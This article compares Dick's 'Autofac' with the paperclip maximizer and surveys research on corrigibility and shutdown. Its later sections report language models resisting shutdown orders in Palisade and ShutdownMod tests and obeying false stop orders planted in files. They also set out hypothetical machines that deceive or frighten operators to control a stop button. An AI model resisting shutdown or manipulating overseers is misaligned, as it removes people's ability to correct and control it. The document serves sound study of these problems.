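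Several viewers noticed that Amazon was paying for the episode. A contributor to numaner's discussion found it amusing to watch on Amazon Prime what was "probably Jeff Bezos's dream world," and Den of Geek's reviewer thought the irony might be the most satisfying thing in the episode. Jones's doctoral thesis on Dick, *Partial solutions to the menace* (2021), makes the broader point that Dick attacked consumerism, yet his work is now a valuable property for film studios and streaming services. Jones's main example is Amazon's campaign for its series of *The Man in the High Castle*, which decorated New York subway cars with the symbols of Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. The comparison between Amazon and the factory is limited, though, because Amazon sends people what they have ordered and loses money if they stop ordering, whereas the factory in the episode can repair its customers until they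 start again.

### Which explanation the episode adopts

The episode mainly adopts the economic explanation, out of the four, for why the factories don't stop. The goods are unwanted, the factory treats people as outlets for them, and when the people run out it makes replacements. This is closer to Pohl's "The Waging of the Peace," with its flood of goods nobody will buy, than to Dick's story, in which the settlers want the goods and would like to run the machines. The episode also reverses the happy ending of "The Midas Plague," in which robots use up the surplus so that people don't have to, because it leaves no people to benefit.

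The stopping rule survives in an altered form, since the loop is a worse version of Dick's trap. O'Neill's theory about lost messages, a weak account of his own network, returns at the very end as a fairly good account of the one in the episode. O'Neill hoped to rediscover the Institute's signals, but nobody from the Institute was left to ask. Beacham brings the inventor back as a copy and gives her a way into the network. Her input is the first from a customer to change what the factory does, and unlike an argument or a request, it works without the factory's agreement.

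The episode makes the least use of the idea that the factories are living things. It has one factory to defeat, no rival factory fighting it for tungsten, and no metal seeds. The factory manufactures customers, which keeps it in business, but a factory ordered to go on supplying consumers would do the same without any instinct for survival. The androids are the ones that struggle to stay alive. Numaner wondered whether their reproductive systems work, and this is unclear from the reviews. If they don't work, Emily has destroyed the only machine that could make more androids.

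## Comparison with the paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach, including what people need to live, into paperclips or machinery for making them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2003, forty-eight years after "Autofac" appeared. Both the thought experiment and the story involve harmless goods, machines without malice, and a planet losing its raw materials.

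### Bostrom's example

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) mentions paperclips in only two passages. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thinks such a mind could serve humanity without any wish to rebel, but it could equally have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal." Later he explains that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in the goal system. The machine would then start turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

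Bostrom's argument for why the machine would resist applies to goals in general. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it could turn itself into an agent that wants Y. It judges this option, like every other, by how much X will result. An agent that wants Y will probably produce less X, so the original agent does not make the change.

Bostrom offers this argument as reassurance. He reasons that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal should stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. He therefore recommends building superintelligence with an explicit top goal. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a bad goal should keep it. Even so, the paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible," because it could help with other dangers.

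### What Yudkowsky meant

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the example for about as long as Bostrom. In *Paperclip maximizer*, he defines the machine as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. People matter to it only as a source of atoms. Its score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. A thousand paperclips that last a year count as much as 365,000 that last a day, so the machine has a reason to guard old paperclips as well as make new ones.

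It is unclear who thought of the example first. LessWrong's older wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom's paper. Its successor, *Squiggle Maximizer*, says Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

The new name reflects a disagreement about the moral of the thought experiment. Many readers assumed that the mistake was instructing the AI to make paperclips, an error AI researchers call an outer alignment failure. According to the later entry, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. The AI might end up valuing microscopic squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips.

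"Autofac" is much closer to the version Yudkowsky disowns, because its network carries out instructions that the Institute of Applied Cybernetics recorded on tape. Dick's later remark about factories developing a survival instinct is closer to Yudkowsky's meaning, since nobody would have chosen survival as the goal, but the plot doesn't depend on such an instinct.

### Intelligence and goals

The "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom named in 2012, partly supports the thought experiment. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible and does not establish which goals real AI systems are likely to have.

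Thinking about the purpose of paperclips would change a paperclip maximizer's behaviour only if it cared about that purpose. A common objection is that an intelligent machine would notice how silly its goal was. In an exchange on the SL4 mailing list around 2004, one participant imagined the machine thinking about what paperclips are for, switching from metal to plastic, moving on to report covers, and finally reconsidering whether to stick papers together at all. The reply was, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

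Yudkowsky later put the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange published by Econlib (2016). Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

The battered ore cart near the end of "Autofac" is a good example of the thesis. By then the factories have designed better bombs than any in the human war, yet the Kansas City factory is still trying to bring in material, guiding home a cart with a few scraps of metal torn from wrecked machines along the way.

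The other idea concerns instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The designers wouldn't have to program any of this, because staying on and gaining computing power would help the robot win games. Bostrom's 2012 list of such goals includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

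In Dick's story, guns are the clearest case of a means to an end. Nobody in the settlements has ordered any, but the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories need them to get tungsten, which they need to make goods for people. The same night, the Kansas City factory suspends all shipments, so pursuing the means has already stopped the deliveries it was supposed to support.

### The case that Dick anticipated the idea

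Most of the plot would be the same if Dick's factories made paperclips instead of milk. They would still use up half a dozen basic minerals, send out search teams for the last scraps, and repair their machines when people broke them. They could still fire metal seeds from a nozzle. The final conversation also follows the order of Bostrom's scenario, which begins with the Earth and then extends into space. Morrison guesses that the seeds are landing all over the Earth, and then O'Neill imagines networks throughout the universe.

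The factories also show that a machine can do great harm without treating people as enemies. Before Detroit's machines arrive, Perine throws a rock at one of the Pittsburgh carts hauling away the tungsten. The rock bounces off and the cart goes on loading. Later O'Neill walks up to the nozzle and picks up a smashed capsule, and the mechanism does not react.

Dick's version is in one respect more troubling than the paperclip example, because its machines are given a worthy goal, feeding the survivors of a nuclear war, and a responsible government might well give that order. According to LessWrong's older entry, paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer. The entry adds that a worthy goal could go just as wrong, since a machine that instantly vaporized everyone would have eliminated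 cancer.

"Autofac" also does without an intelligence explosion, an assumption that makes many people doubt the paperclip story. In the usual version of that story, the AI keeps improving its own intelligence until it far surpasses people. LessWrong's later entry allows for a version without this step, in which a system of only borderline general intelligence might use some narrow trick to take over a society that has already automated most things. Dick's network needs no such trick, because people handed over their industry during the war and then lost the means of taking it back.

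### Where the factories differ

The resemblance is weaker when one compares the machines' goals and abilities.

| | Dick's network | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supplying people with what it calculates they need | Making as many paperclips as possible |
| People | Customers | Material, and a possible threat |
| When it would stop | When its output only duplicates other people's | Never |
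| Territory | One area for each autofac, with no limit on the total | Everything it can reach |
| Others of its kind | Rivals for materials | Possible partners |
| Ability | Good at making things, poor at dealing with people | Better than people at nearly everything |

People's role differs greatly between the two scenarios. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* quotes a 2014 interview in which Bostrom said a paperclip AI would soon realise it was "much better if there were no humans," because people might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. In the economic terms used in the Econlib exchange, leaving someone alive has an opportunity cost, measured in paperclips.

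Dick's network would lose its purpose if everyone died. It seriously harms the settlers by taking materials they will need and by refusing to let them run anything, but it leaves them alive.

The network also lacks the maximizer's cunning. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, and the Econlib summary lists persuading the programmers among the things a maximizer would want to do. The factory representative, by contrast, recites its stopping rule to a man who has just demanded that the network shut down. Its replacement then tells the same man about the shortage of raw materials, which gives him the idea for his plan. A maximizer that understood people would have concealed the shortage or lied about it.

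The tungsten war is also hard to explain if the factories are maximizers. A paperclip counts the same whoever makes it, so two paperclip maximizers would not fight over a heap of steel but would let whichever factory could use it better have it. Dick describes his autofacs as "equal in all respects," yet Pittsburgh and Detroit destroy much of the heap and much of each other fighting over it. Each factory must be working for its own area or its own intake, not for the total. A network that aimed to maximize total supplies would have divided the tungsten, and O'Neill's plan would have failed.

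This also explains why the area limits hold for five years and then collapse. The exploring crews and ore carts follow their instructions to ignore one another, and none of them looks for a way around the boundaries. A maximizer would treat a boundary as an obstacle unless its goal included respecting it. Dick's factories stay within their limits until two of them lack the same metal in a sector where their equipment overlaps and the boundaries don't determine which factory should get it.

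These differences make the network easier to defeat than a maximizer, but it is still dangerous. Even with limited intelligence and a rule for stopping, it has stripped the planet of several minerals.

### Asking for a fixed number

A maximizer never finishes, and an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips might not stop either. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI that has been ordered to make exactly one million paperclips and has made them. It still can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be false. Checking again would make it slightly more certain, and better checking equipment would make it more certain still. If the AI cares about nothing else, it has a reason to keep building such equipment forever.

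In an outline of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher lists the paperclip maximizer under "infrastructure profusion," one of three categories of what Bostrom calls malignant failure. The other two are perverse instantiation, where the AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate, and mind crime, where it mistreats minds that it simulates.

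An example with invented numbers shows where the danger comes from. The AI's score is its probability of having succeeded. After the first count, there is one chance in a thousand that the total is wrong, and each recount cuts the remaining chance of error by nine-tenths.

| Recount | Chance of error afterwards | Gain from this recount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
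| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

The gain shrinks each time but never reaches zero, so an AI with no penalty for recounting always has a reason to do it again. If each recount subtracts 0.00001 on the same scale, the AI stops after two, because a third would subtract more than it added. So a fixed number is not enough by itself, and the AI's goal also has to penalize using up resources.

A reading-group post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, makes the related suggestion that short deadlines and goals that need few resources should give an AI less reason to build infrastructure and more reason to start on the task. Bostrom also considered an AI that would accept, say, a 95% chance of success. Such an AI would not need to check endlessly, but he warned that it might still adopt an enormous plan if that was the first adequate one it found.

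Dick's network would probably pass Bostrom's test, because nothing in the story suggests that it doubts its own figures. Its representative reports, based on random sampling, that there is no outside production, and considers the matter closed. If its tapes had set a limit of ten million gallons of milk, the network would presumably have trusted its own count and stopped delivering at that point.

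But somebody would have had to decide what to count, because milk, unlike paperclips, gets used up. If the network counts the gallons it has sent out, it will finish on schedule even if the settlers have no other food by then. A time limit has the same weakness. If it counts the gallons the settlers have in stock, it may never finish, because they drink some every day. The opening scene suggests that the network does something like the latter, since it replaces a smashed load at once instead of recording it as delivered.

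A fixed total wouldn't have prevented the war either. A factory still a million gallons short of its target and out of tungsten would have had as much reason to fight for the heap as a factory with no target. The seeds make the problem worse, because if every new factory starts its own count from zero, a thousand of them with a target of a million gallons each will aim to make a billion gallons. The Institute would have needed to set one target for the whole network, and each autofac would have needed data on what the others had already made.

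### Whether the idea came from Dick

No established literary critic or AI researcher seems to have compared "Autofac" with the paperclip maximizer in print, but the comparison does appear in online comments. One commenter thought the maximizer was a better parallel for the story than von Neumann's machines, but noted that the factories' goals at least look good for people.

The existing scholarly comparison is between "Autofac" and von Neumann's work. Srinivasan's student essay, written two years before Bostrom's paper, traces the self-reproducing machine from von Neumann through "Autofac" to a 1980 NASA report on factories that would copy themselves on the Moon. Bostrom's paper draws on the same tradition, and its list of technologies that a superintelligence could develop includes "von Neumann probes," spacecraft that reproduce themselves as they travel between the stars. So the seeds in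 "Autofac" and the paperclip factories in space probably resemble each other because both come from the familiar idea of self-reproducing machines.

One possible link between Dick and Bostrom is Anders Sandberg, who wrote the online glossary whose claim about "Autofac" Srinivasan disputed. The glossary was up by March 2000, so Sandberg knew about the story before Bostrom's paper came out, and he later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. This is weak evidence of influence, because it doesn't show that Bostrom had read "Autofac," and his reference list contains no fiction. Arbitrary goals and accidental catastrophes are also common enough in folklore that he could easily have come up with the idea without Dick.

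### A game from the factory's side

Dick tells "Autofac" from the viewpoint of people outside the factories, and readers see inside a working one only for a moment, through a hole that a machine then seals. In Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips*, the player instead acts as the AI that makes the paperclips.

The game starts with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the paperclips and buys machines that make more, until, as Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* puts it, "the game is basically playing itself." The AI's human owners give it more computing capacity as they come to trust it. It can earn more trust through good works such as curing cancer, which the player pursues mainly because trust leads to more paperclips. Then it releases "HypnoDrones" to take control of humanity. With no customers left to please, the player turns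 the Earth and then the rest of the universe into paperclips.

In the last stage of Lantz's game, the player sends out probes that copy themselves. Some of the copies drift from the original goal and become enemies, so the player has to spend resources fighting machines of the same design. Dick's factories, by contrast, fight because they need the same tungsten. If the player wins, the final task is to dismantle the probes, factories and computers for the last of the wire.

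The game makes the absence of malice easy to understand. Most players release the drones because a number is going up too slowly, not out of hatred for humanity. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a 2017 Rhizome essay on the game, quotes a late-night text from the writer's friend, who was about to release some drones and thought that "it'll all be over."

The same essay treats Bostrom's thought experiment as "a horror story about accumulation," which is close to the economic reading of "Autofac." It argues that Bostrom criticises the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it. The essay discusses Dick's *Time Out of Joint* (1959) rather than "Autofac." In that novel, a man lives in a fake town that keeps him solving a newspaper puzzle, which actually predicts where missiles will fall. The essay contrasts Dick's aliens and androids, which usually stand in for people, with Bostrom's AI, whose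 logic nobody could understand. The network in "Autofac" fits neither description, because it is nothing like a person but explains its logic to O'Neill in a sentence.

### Whether the maximizer resembles present AI

Bostrom's argument that an agent will keep its goal applies to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure." He admitted that it need not apply to people, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no single top goal. Today's language models don't fit the description well either. Developers train them on text and then adjust them with further training, and no line of code states the finished model's goal. Some critics conclude that the maximizer describes a kind of AI nobody is building.

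Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow their AI systems instead of designing them, so a very capable system could end up with goals that nobody intended and nobody can find by reading the code. This is the squiggle version of the thought experiment, which doesn't require anyone to have given a foolish order.

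Much of the criticism of the book concerns how closely AI training resembles evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes yet produced people who use contraception. The philosopher Will MacAskill replied that developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training conditions, test a system in many situations and correct the problems they find. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which it does too little to defend. If AI improves gradually, people have more chances to notice a bad goal while they can still correct it.

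The Rhizome essay raises the simpler objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world ought to be able to work out what its creators meant. It probably could, but it might not act on that understanding, as O'Neill's interview with the factory representative illustrates.

The dispute has limited bearing on "Autofac" because Dick's factories run on written instructions, like much ordinary automation. Evidence about the goals of trained models therefore neither supports nor undermines his portrayal of the factories. The dispute becomes more relevant when the seeds start building new factories, because copying can change the instructions by accident.

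In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts that the maximizer would be catastrophic for humanity but suspects that the world it made would be "surprisingly rich." Making paperclips on a vast scale would take mining, energy, interplanetary travel and a great deal of science, and the machines doing the work might develop something like friendship, rivalry or art. He points out that evolution in effect selected only for reproduction, yet it produced music and civilization. The short story *The Last Paperclip* tries to make the best case for a similar position, that a superintelligent AI would be good enough if all anyone wanted was for it to be interesting. In a note, its author says he does not advocate building one.

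Arun thinks the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the goal. If one does, the machines would be like the cells of a single body, with occasional cancers. Otherwise, machines that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips would gradually take over, until making paperclips was only a leftover behavior.

Dick's network has no central authority, or none that stops its members from bombing one another. By Arun's reasoning, making milk could therefore become the leftover habit in the Kansas City factory's descendants, much as it would after a copying error in the seeds. The story also casts doubt on his suggestion that machines running identical software might cooperate almost perfectly. The autofacs are equal in all respects, yet they fight for more than a year because identical machines cooperate only if they are pursuing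 the same result, and each autofac is trying to get the tungsten for itself.

A rich civilization of machines would be little comfort to the settlers, who would have no part in it. O'Neill is the only settler who comes close to Arun's view. He says "That would be neat" about the idea that some seeds might leave the Earth, but Dick doesn't indicate how sincere the remark is.

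## Whether such a machine could be made to accept a stop order

In "Autofac", nobody alive knows the order that would stop the network. If O'Neill had rediscovered it, he would still have needed the factories to obey it. A very capable machine might refuse even without a survival instinct, because it has to stay in operation to achieve its other goals.

### Why a reward for stopping goes wrong

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible machine. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. And it must remain correctable as it modifies itself or builds other machines.

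Dick's network is more honest than one might expect, since its representative tells O'Neill the real stopping rule. It does worst on repairs, because it mends trucks, fences and representatives within minutes but in five years has done nothing about its broken connection with the Institute. A corrigible network would have treated the loss of its operators as a fault and looked for replacements. O'Neill would have been an obvious candidate, and the survivors would not have had to fake a complaint about the milk to get the network's attention.

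The obvious way to make a machine accept a stop order is to reward it for stopping. "Corrigibility", a paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others, shows why the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autofac scores 100 if it keeps running and a different score if people press its stop button, which they are 50% likely to do. By giving up 5 points of production, the factory can cut that chance to 10%, perhaps by misleading people, or raise it to 90%, perhaps by frightening them. If the score for being stopped is well below 100, the factory gains by preventing the press, and if it is well above 100, the factory gains by provoking it.

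| Score for shutting down | Leaving the button alone | Preventing the press | Provoking the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the reward is low, the factory protects itself from its operators. If the reward is high, it tries to get them to press the button, and the surest way may be to do something terrible. With these numbers, it leaves the button alone only when the reward is between about 89 and 101, and the range narrows as interfering gets easier. The right reward also changes when the factory's prospects do. If it finds a new seam of ore, it expects more from running, so the old reward is too low.

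Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. It continually adjusts the machine's reward for shutting down to match what the machine would have expected from carrying on, so the machine never gains by spending resources to influence whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws in this method.

One problem concerns the other machines that such a system builds. A system that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make that machinery obey the stop button, because the adjustment that makes it indifferent to shutdown compensates it for whatever goes wrong afterwards. This would matter at the end of Dick's story, when the factory sends out capsules to start new factories. If fitting each capsule with a receiver for the stop order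 took any metal at all, an indifferent factory would leave the receiver out, and O'Neill could shut down the Kansas City factory but not the new ones.

The other flaw is that the machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected score of 5. But if the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it keeps running only if the coin lands heads, so it values the plan at 10. An autofac built this way might rig its stop button to be pressed if its search for tungsten fails, then proceed as though it were certain to find some.

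Penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button would leave the machine's motive in place, so it would look for methods the penalties didn't cover. The paper compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It concluded that nobody yet had a solution that met all its requirements.

### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the problem by remarking that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, meaning that a machine given a task has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, later proposed making the machine unsure what people want.

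In their game, a robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can go ahead without permission, for instance by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce its plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but only the person knows whether the action would.

Suppose a robot's planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 5 on average, because a person who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by its own standard if it leaves the off switch alone.

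A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, because it gets 10 either way if the person makes no mistakes. If the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9 on average, and the robot does better to disable the switch. A less certain robot can tolerate some human mistakes and still do better by waiting, but that tolerance shrinks quickly as its confidence rises.

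| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The person's decision also has to carry information. If a coin toss decided whether to switch off the robot in the first row, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would go ahead.

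Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to people. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Dick's network treats the settlers much like that toddler. Its tapes describe milk as essential and allow no doubt, which puts it in the bottom row of the table, where any human error makes deferring a mistake. O'Neill's trick can't have helped, because men who smash a microscope and spit out wholesome milk don't look like good judges of what is good for them.

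Adding doubt about milk to the tapes might not have freed the settlers, because the network may be right about the milk. They are disputing who runs the factories, so the tapes would have needed doubt about whether people wanted the network to supply them at all. Soares and his co-authors had made a similar objection a year before the game appeared. They imagined a machine that must maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

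A machine can also have too much doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, since a robot that is very unsure defers so often that it is of little use. An autofac that needed approval for every carton would have struggled to feed people under bombardment.

A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), lets the person send the robot a message and finds that the person has no incentive to lie. In "Autofac," O'Neill does lie about the milk, because the complaint form has no place to ask for a shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes close to providing that option. In its model, the person sends a shutdown command along with their preferences about what the machine should do, so the machine doesn't have to infer the command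 from a complaint.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more optimistic about plain requests. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that his dog drops things it finds on walks when told to, even though it would rather eat them. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so a machine that cares about people's wishes should take it seriously. The network in "Autofac" does not meet that condition, because it acts on its own calculation of people's needs and not on their wishes.

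### Learning to avoid the button

A machine that learns from experience could also learn by accident to resist a stop order. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. If operators sometimes interrupt the machine during a rewarding task, it may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

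A machine's method of learning can affect whether it avoids being stopped. In an invented example, a delivery truck can take a hill road worth 10 or a valley road worth 7. Half the time it takes the hill road, an operator makes it turn back and it earns nothing. A truck that learns from what it ends up doing will value the hill road at 5 and switch to the valley, where nobody stops it. A truck that learns from the best action open to it at each point will still value the hill road at 10, so it will keep taking that road and the operator can keep stopping it.

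The first truck uses Sarsa and the second uses Q-learning, both standard methods. According to MIRI (2016), the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, the proof covers Q-learning as it stands and Sarsa after an easy modification.

The closest parallel in Dick's story is the better fence that the Chicago factory built after O'Neill's raid. A safely interruptible factory would not have learned from an operator's interruption to keep operators out. But the factory had no reason to regard O'Neill as an operator, and building a better fence is a normal response to a thief who shorts out the old one. The method also works only if somebody has a working button. It would have kept the Institute from gradually losing control of the factories, but it could not have restored that control once the Institute was gone.

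### Having no preference about when it ends

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's interest in its own lifespan by training it to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories," or POST. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-day life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-day life and any twenty-day life. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably picks one option over the other, so an agent with no preference picks at random.

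The proposal is meant to work even if the agent's goal is a bad one, such as making paperclips. In Thornley's example, people want to shut the agent down, and it can either allow this or give up one paperclip to resist.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

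An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting yields more paperclips on average. A POST agent compares only outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time. If shutdown comes early, not resisting yields 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it comes late, 3 instead of 2. Not resisting is better in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown. It behaves roughly like a person who is convinced that nothing they do can change when they will die.

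Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between short and long lives would not end up resisting half the time by choosing at random. This is because a competent agent never treats shutdown at any particular time as impossible, so it always chooses between gambles over the same set of lifespans, as in the example, and it does have preferences between those. He also argues that the agent can avoid being exploited through the gaps in its preferences by making a plan and sticking to it. Otherwise, someone could offer it a series of trades that leave it worse off, which might prompt it to fill the gaps in.

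The proof holds only where resisting shutdown sets back the agent's own goals. Under POST, the Kansas City factory in "Autofac" would have no reason to spend metal on a sealed assembly line that is useful only after everything else is destroyed, so the last scene might never happen. But Chicago could still build its fence. Raids reduce production however long the factory runs, so the fence saves more production than it uses up, and it would keep out a man with a stop order as well as a thief. The proposal also doesn't cover the seeds, because Thornley deliberately leaves aside the part of corrigibility that concerns new machines. A POST factory would not close because O'Neill asked it to, though it would not give up production to stop him from closing it.

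In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a reward that trains simple agents to behave this way. The agents play small grid games in which they collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. An agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing games of the same length. The trained agents vary the length and still collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they have.

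Thorstad objects that this last measure does not show what a neutral agent gives up. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A neutral agent picks between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying tax whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated such a comparison. He argues that the tax dodger reasons badly because he would rather pay and stay free than go to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one.

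That defends the agent's logic but doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint about usefulness, which the Institute would have shared. The Institute was building factories for a war and wanted them to put some effort into surviving the enemy's bombs. The settlers needed factories that would let their own side switch them off. Neutrality about shutdown doesn't distinguish between being bombed by the enemy and being switched off by one's own side.

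*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and recommends giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people how capable it had become. The standing objection, listed in the bottom row of the first table, is that the AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

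Dick's network has a condition for shutting down, but meeting that condition is not one of its goals. If it were, the network would have had every reason to give Morrison the synthetic milk equipment and teach him to use it. It could also have stopped the trucks to make people start farming. The tungsten war has more or less that effect.

### How present models respond

Researchers can now directly test whether AI agents based on language models accept a stop order. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. It counted a model as resisting if the model went on to answer later problems.

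By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they specified that it should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

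Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which order took priority. The team ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and on o3 and o4-mini, telling them that allowing shutdown mattered more than the maths and explaining exactly how to comply. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini in all 500 runs each. They still complied when the team warned them that a newer model would replace them. In another version, the shutdown order came only after the models had handed in their answers, and again all of them complied.

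Gemini's written reasoning supported the team's explanation. When it resisted, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its work, and often that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. They still disagree about how reassuring that is. The DeepMind team argues that clearer wording easily fixed the problem. Its critics answer that the theory of instrumental goals predicts that a model will resist shutdown in order to finish a task, and that nobody can write a clarifying sentence for every situation in advance. Both seem to be right, but the team's result is good evidence only about models that put instructions first.

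Thorstad adds that the Palisade study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. A much broader test, *ShutdownMod*, appeared in October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted a stop order partway through recordings of AI agents working on software. They tried six wordings of the order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, on seven recent models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether the order carried their operator's signature.

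The models kept working in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check and hid 32 false stop orders for each model in the files it was reading. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Kept working, signature check available | Kept working, no check available | Obeyed a false order |
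|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who is giving the order, a model that stops readily tends to stop for anyone. Gemini obeyed most of the false orders, while Qwen obeyed none of them but ignored nearly half of the real ones. The Institute faced a similar choice, because the enemy might learn a stop command or the survivors might lose it. A signature check would not remove the risk of loss, since it works well only while somebody still has the key.

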